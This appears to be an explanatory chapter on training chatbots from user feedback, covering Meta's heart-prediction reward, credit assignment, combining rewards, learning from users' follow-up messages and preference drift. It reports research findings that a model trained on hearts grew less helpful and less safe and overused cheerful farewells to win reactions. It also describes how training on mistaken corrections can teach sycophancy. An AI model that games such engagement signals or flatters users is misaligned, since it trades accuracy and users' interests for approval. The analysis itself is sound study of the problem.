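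Star ratings need less interpretation, but developers still have to choose which ratings count as good. On Chai's app, 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars. Irvine and colleagues found that a reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one trained to predict three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. When so many ratings are at the maximum, avoiding bad replies seems to matter more than seeking the best ones.

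### From labels to P[Love]

Han and colleagues trained a classifier called P[Love] to estimate the probability that a response will get a heart. The classifier is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that outputs this probability, $s$. Each of its one million training examples contains up to ten turns of history, the user's latest prompt, the response and a label $y$, which is 1 if the response got a heart and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the loss $-y\log s-(1-y)\log(1-s)$, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the actual outcome.

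The Bradley-Terry method compares responses to the same prompt, but hearts come from different people in different conversations, so the classifier may learn which users or topics attract hearts instead of what makes one response better than another. To test how much losing the pairing matters, Meta used annotators' comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers kept one response at random from each pair, labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not, and trained a classifier on these labels. It was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This suggests that losing the pairing does little harm, but the test used only responses that annotators had judged, whereas almost none of the responses in Meta's logs have user feedback.

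At the natural rate, a million messages would include about 1,000 hearts, and a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting none. Han and colleagues therefore increased the share of hearted messages to 10%. This raised the odds of a heart in the data from 1/999 to 1/9, a factor of 111. Unless developers correct for it, the classifier's scores carry the same inflation, and the true probability $p$ follows from the score $s$ like this:

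$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{111}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 111, or a true chance of about 0.9%. A score of 0.1 means a true chance of 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 means 7.5%. The true chance always rises with the score, so the inflated scores still work for picking the best of several responses to one prompt.

Average scores are less safe to compare, because a chatbot with a higher average can have a lower true heart rate. If one chatbot's responses all score 0.5, its average is 0.5 and its true heart rate is 0.9%. If half of another's responses score 0.9 and the rest score 0, its average is only 0.45, but its true heart rate is about 3.7%. Before releasing a new model, Meta uses average scores to predict how it will do, and this worked well in practice. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with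 the change in hearts when real users tried each version. With only ten versions, a standard 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong.

P[Love] works decently on individual messages. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scores the hearted one higher 85% of the time. Its highest scores go to warm, encouraging messages and farewells. Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gives low scores to proper refusals because users seldom give them hearts. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data hardly helped, so the team kept those examples and relied on a separate safety reward.

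### Crediting earlier turns

Suppose the cooking assistant asks about the age of the yeast and the water, explains that hot water kills yeast, gives a better temperature and finally says "Happy baking!" The user puts a heart on that last message. Meta's labels give "Happy baking!" a 1 and the explanation that helped a 0. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a reaction at the end of a long conversation may be due to earlier responses. Working out which ones is the problem of credit assignment.

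For Chai, Irvine and colleagues labelled the last $K$ replies of each conversation bad and all the earlier ones good. In live tests, $K=2$ worked best. The rule is based on the assumption that people leave because of what they have just read, so it labels the last two replies bad even when the user left with the problem solved, and it labels an early mistake good if the user carried on despite it.

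A common alternative gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, does this after sampling several conversations from the same starting point and comparing their final rewards. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling upset users, argues that a single final score cannot identify which turns helped and which did harm. Over enough conversations, useful turns should still receive more credit on average because they appear more often in successful ones, but learning this way takes a lot of data.

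Jaques and colleagues passed credit backwards with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward that follows each action:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a heart worth 1 after the fifth response adds about 0.66 to the value of the first, if the first response reliably leads to it. NJFun estimated values in a similar way for its 62 states, but in free text almost no state occurs twice, so a neural network has to estimate the values. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates favours actions the network overestimates, and a system learning from old logs cannot try those actions to correct the estimates. Jaques and colleagues reduced the problem by making several estimates and using the lowest.

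A language model can also read the transcript and divide a conversation's rating among its remarks. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) used recorded video calls between people, averaging 31 minutes, after which each person rated how good the conversation had made them feel. OpenAI's o3-mini split each rating among the other speaker's remarks, with instructions to make the shares add up to the rating. In a second version, it also received descriptions of the listener's face and voice. A small reward model learned to predict these shares from text alone, and the researchers used it to train a Llama 2 chatbot.

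When crowdworkers chose which chatbots they would talk to again, they picked the untrained Llama in 16% of cases, the version trained on text-based credit in 20%, and the version that also used faces and voices in 21%. They picked the chatbot trained with an older method, which combines the final score with hand-written rules about facial expressions, in 23%. They picked the one trained with a method that splits the score statistically, without using what anyone said or how they reacted, in only 2%. So poor credit assignment can make a chatbot worse than no training would, and a language model can replace most of the hand-written rules.

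There is less evidence that the credit went to the right remarks. The text-based shares added up to the final score far more accurately than those of earlier methods, but they were no higher for remarks that drew a positive facial expression than for others. When the model received the listener's reactions, its shares were slightly higher for remarks that drew a positive expression. The researchers trained each system only once, and *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* warns that small changes to the prompt can shift the shares considerably.

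A reward after every turn makes the problem easier. In *EIBench*, a simulated user's emotional state changes after each reply, and training rewards both that change and the final result. Trying several replies at every turn and comparing the outcomes would be the cleanest method, but four options at each of ten turns would require over a million conversations. *MICA* (2026), which trains chatbots for emotional support, avoids this by combining two quantities for each turn: the immediate reward compared with those in other sampled conversations, and the total reward that follows. Both systems need a score for every turn, but real users react to very few turns.

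### Putting several rewards on one scale

A chatbot trained only for hearts would have no incentive to refuse a dangerous request, so developers combine rewards. The obvious way is a weighted sum, but the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores, and the P[Love] scale is inflated. Suppose a developer scores each response by 0.7 times its helpfulness plus 0.3 times its P[Love] score. If response A has a P[Love] score of 0.5 and response B has 0.1, A gets a bonus of 0.12, enough to make up for being 0.17 points less helpful. With the true probabilities, 0.9% and 0.1%, the bonus is about 0.002, enough to make up for only about 0.003 points.

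Taking the logarithm of the odds removes the distortion. The factor of 111 becomes a constant 4.7 added to every score, which has no effect when training compares responses. But log-odds and helpfulness scores still have different units, and the reward that varies most will dominate the sum. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes this problem in image generation, where one reward was a preference score and the other a pass-or-fail checklist.

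The usual remedy is to subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) shows that it matters whether this is done before or after the rewards are added. GRPO adds the rewards first and normalises the total, so the better of two responses to a prompt gets the same credit whether it is better on one reward or on both. If the rewards are normalised first and then added, a response that is better on both gets twice as much credit as one that is better on only one. In the image experiment, training on either reward alone made the other worse, while combining them this way improved both.

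Normalising exaggerates the differences between responses that score almost the same. Four answers to a tax question might all have almost no chance of a heart, yet dividing by their tiny standard deviation would make the differences between them count as much as large differences in accuracy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) limits this effect by normalising its secondary rewards over a whole batch of responses and giving them a weight of only 0.1.

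Developers can also use a gate, which counts one reward only if the response passes a test on another. Han and colleagues propose this for later work, counting P[Love] only for responses that are already helpful. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) used gated rewards to train the AI search on RedNote, a Chinese social platform, and reports that in a live test engagement improved and users needed to rephrase their searches less. The test compared the new model with the old one, so it does not show how much the gate contributed.

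Meta largely avoided the question of scale by giving each reward its own prompts. The helpfulness reward scored responses to instructions and reasoning problems, the safety reward those to attempts to elicit harm, and P[Love] those to prompts from real users. For each prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote four responses and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

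### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions and counted the hearts on at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love Reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
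| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, these gains raise the number of hearts per million prompts from 1,000 to roughly 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The aggressive version's increase is well established, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval runs from just under 1% to 19%. That interval treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is greater and the moderate gain might be indistinguishable from zero in an analysis that accounts for repeat users.

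Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so these percentages mean little and the differences between scores are more informative. If every pair of responses differed by the average gap in score, annotators would prefer the baseline to the moderate version about 52% of the time and to the aggressive version about 56% of the time. Safety violations, measured on prompts designed to provoke them, rose by about 1.4 percentage points in both versions, so most of the increase had already occurred at the smaller weight.

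The aggressive version also learned to overuse farewells such as "bye, sending love!", and it repeatedly told users who typed gibberish to take care. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues trace this to users' habit of giving hearts as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Farewells were therefore rewarded for hearts that users were probably giving for the rest of the conversation.

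However, the extra goodbyes account for little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" get twice the usual number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely tone. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks and almost no change in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

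### Does retention vouch for the signal?

Meta justifies training on hearts by arguing that annotators do not necessarily want what users want. Users who give more hearts are more likely to come back, which Meta takes as evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction. Training on P[Love], which predicts hearts, produces more of them, so Meta concludes that the resulting model should satisfy users better.

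The claim about prediction has the best support, though the ten models behind the 0.95 correlation had not been trained on P[Love]. After training on P[Love], the average score rose by 18% and 33%, and real hearts by 9.7% and 28%, so the predictions still held up reasonably well. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a weaker result for a recommender system, where one training method improved some reward scores but produced no significant change in engagement when real users tried it.

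The inference from retention to satisfaction is much weaker. The regression compares different people, and those who enjoy chatting with an AI or are expressive by nature may both give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the quality of a particular reply. Controlling for first-day activity removes only part of this confounding. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect would be tiny. The aggressive version raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, and the odds ratio of 1.08 is for an increase of ten percentage points, so the odds of returning would go up by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report no retention results from the live test.

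We cannot tell from hearts alone whether training raised the share of users who are pleased, $p$, or their tendency to react, $t$. Many pleased users may never tap the heart, so a 28% rise in hearts could reflect a broad improvement, but only if training raised $p$ and left $t$ alone. The goodbyes show that training affected $t$ at least a little. A warmer tone could easily affect both, since people may like it and may also feel that a friendly message calls for a friendly response.

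Chai's experiment is better evidence for the developers, because it assigned users to reward models at random and then measured who came back. It shows that rewards built from behaviour can increase retention. But the reward that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so one signal can be a poor substitute for another. People can also return out of habit even when they are not satisfied.

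Meta could have tested the claim directly by asking a random sample of users in each group, including those who never react to anything, how satisfied they were. Such a survey would not show whether more satisfied users are also better off.

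## Learning from what the user says next

Suppose someone asks how to print text in Python 3 without starting a new line. The assistant writes four paragraphs and ends with `print "Loading",`, which works only in Python 2. The user can press thumbs-down or type "too long, and I asked about Python 3". A thumbs-down carries at most one bit of information, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies it to the whole answer, so the correct parts become less likely along with the wrong ones. Both faults are in the typed complaint, and a model that reads it can usually reply with only the correct code, `print("Loading", end="")`.

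In their test with deliberately damaged answers, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much detail the feedback gave. Telling a small model only that the answer was wrong raised the share of successful repairs by 10 percentage points. Identifying the problem raised it by 17 points, and explaining how to fix it raised it by 32. A larger model, which could repair most answers without feedback, gained about 3, 6 and 9 points. A language model wrote all the feedback, so it was probably clearer than most users' complaints. Real users often give less detail. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), for example, has a separate category for shoppers who reject a recommendation without saying what they want instead.

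A user's complaint comes too late to improve the first answer, and the next person to ask the question won't have complained yet. Training therefore has to teach the model to give the improved second answer on the first try. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes the goal as a model that performs well even when no feedback is available.

### Rewriting the answer

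*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns complaints into preference pairs, using a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In the Python case, the model receives the question, its old answer and the complaint, and writes a revised answer containing one line of Python 3. The revision becomes the preferred response to the original question and the old answer the rejected one. DPO then makes the model more likely to give the short Python 3 answer the first time.

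To find complaints, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the user messages in WildChat. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried the same request again and included some feedback. About 1% were praise. The first category also includes follow-ups that may not be complaints. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it.

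Like the request for vegan pasta, "too long" may reflect only that user's preference. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 36% preferred concise responses and 50% preferred expansive ones. Jin and colleagues therefore have a language model summarise each user's preferences from their past messages in up to five points, which they call a persona. During training, the persona $p_u$ is part of the prompt, so every $\pi(y\mid x)$ in the DPO loss becomes $\pi(y\mid x,p_u)$. The model can then learn to be brief with users whose persona includes a preference for brevity.

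The researchers did not want to train on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B, the small Meta model they were training, write new replies. This weakens the link between complaint and answer, because a user who wrote "too long" was commenting on ChatGPT's answer, and Llama's may have been short.

### Scoring answers against a persona

Many questions get no follow-up. For these, RLHI has a second method that uses only the persona. Suppose the Python user later asks how to read a file and leaves. According to their persona, they like short answers and write Python 3. Llama generates 64 candidate answers, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores each one with the persona in its input. The highest-scoring candidate, perhaps three lines of Python 3, becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. The user's earlier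 complaint therefore affects the reward for a question they gave no feedback on.

Jin and colleagues compared each method with a version that lacked the user's contribution. For the first method, the model in that version rewrote its answers without access to the old answer or the complaint. For the second, the reward model had no access to the persona. The first two columns below use conversations from 100 WildChat users and show how often OpenAI's o3 model judged the new response better than ChatGPT's original, first on fit with the persona and then overall. All models were given the persona when answering. The last two columns are standard benchmarks with no user history.

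| Training | Fits the persona | Better overall | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 31.3% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 54.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 62.5% | 54.9% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with the persona | 62.3% | 52.5% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

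Users' words helped most with personalisation, where they added about eight points in both comparisons. They made almost no difference on the standard benchmarks. Even on the overall measure, rewriting without the complaint produced 16 of the 23.6 points gained. Ten people each judged 50 responses and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained Llama 73% and 74% of the time, but they did not compare these models with the versions that lacked user input.

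The rewrites also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discard a rewrite if the reward model, given the persona, scores it below the original. They also drop pairs if the original answer is short or scores very badly, or if the gap between the two scores is large. Training on rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with the filters, but only 2.5 without them. This is consistent with the mixed results that Liu and colleagues got from similar rewrites.

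A reward model is an imperfect filter for rewrites. If it misses corrections that depended on feedback, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found language-model judges often do, it discards some of the most informative rewrites.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed out the first wrong step in each of 10,000 faulty solutions without saying how to fix it. Training Llama on the resulting rewrites raised its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The experiment had no comparison with rewrites made without this feedback, so how much of the gain came from the feedback is unknown.

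### Re-reading the answer in hindsight

A rewrite changes the whole answer, including sentences the user had no complaint about. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by keeping the original answer and asking the model to score it again. The model first has its usual probability for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. It then gets the same question with the user's follow-up attached, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and computes the probabilities again. The difference is the training signal:

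$$A_i=\log\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the follow-up, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. On average, this moves the model towards what it would have said if it had seen the follow-up first, so the method is called self-distillation. It needs no reward model and no new text.

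With invented probabilities, the Python answer might look like this:

| Token in the original answer | Without the complaint | With the complaint | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word in the correct explanation of a new line | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First word of a paragraph on the history of printing | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 |
| The quotation mark straight after `print` | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 |

The code becomes Python 2 at the last token, because Python 3 needs a bracket there. Training would therefore penalise the digression and the outdated code, but not the explanation.

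Other work suggests that this precision matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a model on criticism from a second model. Training on criticism matched to the solution's steps beat GRPO by 16 points and self-distillation from a correct reference solution by 5. The reference solution was worded differently, so training on it pushed the model to change every token, even in correct steps.

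Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that self-distillation raises the user's hidden reward. They assume that the model treats the follow-up $o$ as Bayesian evidence, so that $\pi(y\mid x,o)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)$. But people say "too long" mostly after long answers, so $p(o\mid x,y)$ is higher for long answers, and a model that followed the formula would make them more likely after this complaint. In practice the method works because the model reads the complaint as an instruction, which the theory does not describe.

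For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a forerunner from 2024. Its creators had searched WildChat for complaints and requests for correction or revision, and kept about 3% of the conversations. The new study trained on 14,000 of these, which contained about 50,000 follow-ups, and repeated the training on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba:

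| Benchmark | Before | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every benchmark when the conversations contain plenty of feedback. With random conversations, most of the improvement disappears. The 1.1-point rise on IFEval amounts to about six of its 541 prompts. A smaller Qwen model gained eight points on AlpacaEval and lost one on maths and coding, and two versions of the open model Olmo barely changed. The conversations came from ChatGPT, so the models were scoring answers they had not written, which probably weakens the signal.

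A change of subject did little harm. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", taking the second message into account hardly changed the probabilities the model assigned to the words in the email, so the model had almost nothing to learn from it. This is an advantage over classifiers, which often mistake a new topic for dissatisfaction. However, the evidence comes from a small set of chosen examples.

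The method adapted much faster to a single user with consistent tastes. A simulated user who wanted concise, casual answers for beginners preferred the trained model's summaries more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. The same language model played both the user and the judge, and it complained every time the style was wrong, which few people would do.

### Replaying a task the user saw once

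Self-distillation can only adjust the answer the model gave. If the model almost never writes one line of Python 3 unprompted, marking down a long Python 2 answer will only slowly teach it to do so. Trying several answers and seeing which one the user likes best would help, but users want to get on with their work. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to explore further with only one piece of feedback per task.

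Their system saves the current state before it starts a task. For the Python question, this is just the conversation so far, but for an assistant that edits files it includes a copy of the files. The user sees one answer and complains once. Later, the model makes seven more attempts from the saved state, without seeing the complaint. A frozen copy of the original model reads the question, the answer the user saw and the complaint, and writes a checklist. It might require that the code runs in Python 3 and that the answer takes no more than a few lines. The frozen copy scores each new attempt against the checklist three times and takes the median. GRPO then trains the model on how each attempt compares with the group's average.

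That average excludes the user's score for the first answer, because the model's self-scores tend to be higher than the live rewards. Suppose the user gives the first answer 0.5 and would have given the seven new ones 0.4 on average, but the model scores them 0.6. If all eight scores were averaged together, the first answer would fall below the average and training would discourage it, even though the user preferred it to the typical new answer. Tan and colleagues checked 100 tasks for this error. In 54 of them, the live attempt was clearly better than average by the true scores, and mixing the two kinds of score would have marked it as worse than average in 29 of those 54. If the model overrates all seven of its own attempts by the same amount, the offset cancels when GRPO subtracts their mean.

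The remaining error differs between attempts. If it never exceeds $\epsilon$, the attempt with the highest self-score is on average at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best of the seven. On those 100 tasks, the average attempt had a true score of 30 out of 100, and the best of seven averaged 60. The attempts with the highest self-scores averaged 50 when the checklist was based on the user's feedback and 44 when it was based on the task alone.

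Tan and colleagues tested the method on 1,800 AI research tasks and 2,000 office tasks. A language model with a hidden marking scheme played the user, and returned a score and a comment on each task. Over the research tasks, a small Google model, Gemma4-E4B, scored 10.7 points more than its untrained version on average. Reinforcement learning on the live attempts alone gained 5.6. On office tasks the figures were +4.5 and −0.4. The researchers then tested the final models on 200 new research tasks:

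| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.3 |
| Self-distillation on the seven attempts | 26.1 |
| Live attempts and the user's scores, with twice as many updates | 38.4 |
| Seven attempts, checklist from the task alone | 37.4 |
| Seven attempts, checklist from the task and the feedback | 41.2 |

As with RLHI, most of the improvement did not depend on what the user said. A checklist based only on the task produced 16 of the 20 points gained. The user's comment still seems to help more than the score. In a shorter run of 320 tasks, the model reached 28.2 with a checklist based on the task alone and 29.1 with one that used the score but not the comment. With both score and comment, it had reached 32.6 after 300 tasks.

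Self-distillation performed badly here, but the test was harsh. The user's comment was about the live attempt, whereas the model used it to re-score seven attempts the user never saw. If one of the seven was already short and in Python 3, "too long, and I asked about Python 3" would be misleading feedback on it.

### When the user is wrong

All three methods assume that the follow-up is a good guide to what the answer should have been. "Too long" nearly always is for that user, who knows best how much they want to read. Follow-ups about facts are less reliable. For example, the assistant might correctly give `print("Loading", end="")` and the user might reply, "No, Python 3 doesn't use brackets with print," because they have mixed up Python 2 and Python 3.

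RLHI would prompt the model to revise its answer in light of this message. The rewriting instructions require the model to stay safe and ethical whatever the user suggests, but they don't mention accuracy. If the model complies, the training pair will rank broken code above working code. The reward model may detect the mistake, since the correct syntax is widely known, but it is less likely to do so for an obscure library. The persona could also include the false belief as a preference for code without brackets, and the reward model would then use that persona to score the pair.

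Self-distillation has no such filter. If the correction hardly changes the probability of the bracket, the model learns almost nothing. If the correction lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.40, $A_i$ is −0.87 and training discourages the right syntax. The only protection is the model's tendency to keep a right answer when a user disputes it, and repeated updates of this kind could weaken that tendency and teach sycophancy. WildFeedback's selection does not help, because a mistaken correction looks just like a justified one. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell benign from adversarial feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up, but did not test this.

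*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a chemistry model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers when told they were wrong, but fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers when told the same. At those rates, revising after a bare "that's wrong" loses more correct answers than it gains once about a fifth of the criticised answers were already right. A complaint that explains the problem should lead to more successful repairs, but a confident false explanation may also persuade the model to abandon more correct answers.

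The replay method is somewhat better protected against misleading feedback, because the model that writes the checklist can also consult the task and any source files. In one test, the feedback contained a false figure and a request for a report instead of the required spreadsheet, and the checklist included neither. In another, the feedback reversed a ranking that the task had clearly defined, and one checklist item repeated the mistake. For the Python question, the item "no brackets after print" would favour any broken attempts among the seven. Subtracting the group's mean would not remove this error, because the error changes the order of the attempts.

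When 80% of comments were deliberately misleading, the model still reached 29.0 in the 320-task run, slightly above the 28.2 it reached with no feedback. This result overstates how well the method copes with mistaken users, because Tan and colleagues falsified only the comments and left the scores accurate. A user who believes the brackets are wrong would also give the answer a low score.

None of these filters deals with the opposite mistake, when a user accepts a wrong answer. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models each night on the attempts that users seemed to have approved. An early version classified "thank you so much for trying" as praise, and three of its five models collapsed after learning from one to three such messages. A later version first checked whether the message was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, this cut the share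 of polite complaints and give-ups misclassified as success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also cut the share of plain acceptances recognised from 70% to 59%.

Kongsilp then tried the stricter filter on customer-service tasks, where simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database. The filter classified their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. The Python user could make the same mistake by saying "perfect, thanks" before running the code. Running the code or checking the database would help in these cases, but interpreting the message more accurately would not.

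## Preference drift and how to track it

Feedback that was accurate when a user gave it can go out of date. Suppose someone asks an assistant for detailed explanations for months, then starts replying "shorter, please". If they now want shorter answers in general, the assistant should stop relying on the earlier feedback. But the user could send the same messages without having changed their general preference.

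Preference drift is change over time in what a user or a population of users prefers, whatever its cause. People drift because they gain experience, change jobs or follow a fashion, and sometimes because of the assistant itself. To separate drift from its look-alikes, it helps to write a user's feedback as

$$f=r_u(x,y,t)+\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the user, $x$ is the request together with the circumstances behind it, $y$ is the response and $t$ is the time. The reward $r_u$ is how much the user values the response, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Drift means $r_u$ changes over time for the same user, the same kind of request and the same response. Feedback can also change because one of the other terms changes.

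### Why a user might start asking for shorter answers

| Explanation | What has changed | Data that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The user's preference | The user now prefers the shorter answer to questions where they used to prefer the longer one |
| Another person | Who is typing | The complaints come from one device, and sessions on the others look the same as before |
| New situation | The requests | The old preference returns whenever the old kind of question does |
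| Noise | Nothing lasting | The user chooses differently when the same comparison comes up twice in one sitting |
| Changed model | The responses | Complaints are no more common than before among answers of the same length |

Average preferences across a whole product can shift because the mix of users changes. Suppose 10% of people on computers and 30% of people on phones find the answers too long. If phone users grow from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall figure rises from 14% to 22%, although nobody's preference has changed. Developers can detect this by following the same people over time.

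Many preferences depend on the situation, so a new situation is easy to mistake for drift. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri et al., 2026) describes a simulated software engineer who wants at most three sentences in reply to a "quick question", but a full derivation when the subject is complex mathematics. If this engineer spends a month fixing urgent faults, almost every request may call for a short answer. An assistant that discards the preference for derivations during that month will then answer the next complex mathematics question too briefly.

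People are also inconsistent, even when they are trying to be careful. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their own usual choice in an average of 6–20% of their answers, and did so more often when the decision was difficult. Repeats within a session measure noise, so if answers differ more between sessions than within them, some of the difference is probably real change. Models fitted to each session's answers agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

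Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices why anyone had changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which could mean that they had settled on what mattered or that they were tired. The researchers suggest giving recent answers more weight when people have really changed their minds, and using training methods that tolerate wrong labels when the changes are noise. Giving recent answers more weight when the changes are noise would make an assistant adapt to random variation. If a user has a 10% chance of complaining about length in any conversation, the probability of three or more complaints in the next ten is 7%, so about 70,000 of a million such users would seem to have changed.

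Online training makes the last explanation in the table more likely, because the model keeps changing. If an update lengthens typical answers from 100 words to 250, people who have always liked 100 will start to complain. Developers can check for this by sending a small random share of requests to the old version. If its answers now draw complaints too, the update is not the whole explanation. A single user rarely provides enough data for any of these tests. The quickest way to find out is to ask whether they want shorter answers from now on or only today.

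### How often preferences change

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) had 160 people complete seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food or competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they said whether it had happened and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

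For 470 events that had happened or were under way, the researchers had all six ratings from before and after. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. 17.5% of events changed preferences, with a 95% interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. This share depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 70% at one point, 46% at two and 7% at four.

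It is also unclear how many of these changes the events caused. Some ratings would have changed anyway, because people use a seven-point scale inconsistently. The dataset includes planned events that fell through, which could serve as a comparison group, but the estimate excludes them. Participants chose the six preferences because they expected the event to affect them, so an arbitrary preference should change less often. Nearly all participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

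Li and colleagues also mention an older view, from the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, that tastes are stable and only seem to change as people accumulate experience. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct advice. One could say that her preferences changed, or that she always preferred directness when short of time. If she has dropped the old preference, the assistant should discard the data about it, but if the preference depends on her job, the assistant should keep the data in case she leaves.

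### Why language models rely on outdated preferences

*HorizonBench* tests whether language models detect changes in a user's preferences. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of generated conversations that average about 163,000 tokens. In one history, a restaurant owner likes stories and imagery when she needs comfort after a breakup. Later her restaurant burns down, she rebuilds it and she wins a heritage award. Before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model has to choose among five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong replies is a story in the style she used to like.

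Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Scores can fall below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without seeing the history, which removed more than 90% of the candidate questions. The scores therefore measure performance on deliberately hard questions, and a typical request would be easier.

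All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but the average difference was small, with 25.1% correct against 27.9% for unchanged preferences. Most of the failures therefore have some other cause. When models chose wrongly, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong answers. Three models had written the conversations, and this bias towards the old preference came almost entirely from those written by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%. In the other two sets it was 25.7% and 24.6%, close to chance. The lower accuracy on changed preferences is the more dependable finding because it appeared in all three sets.

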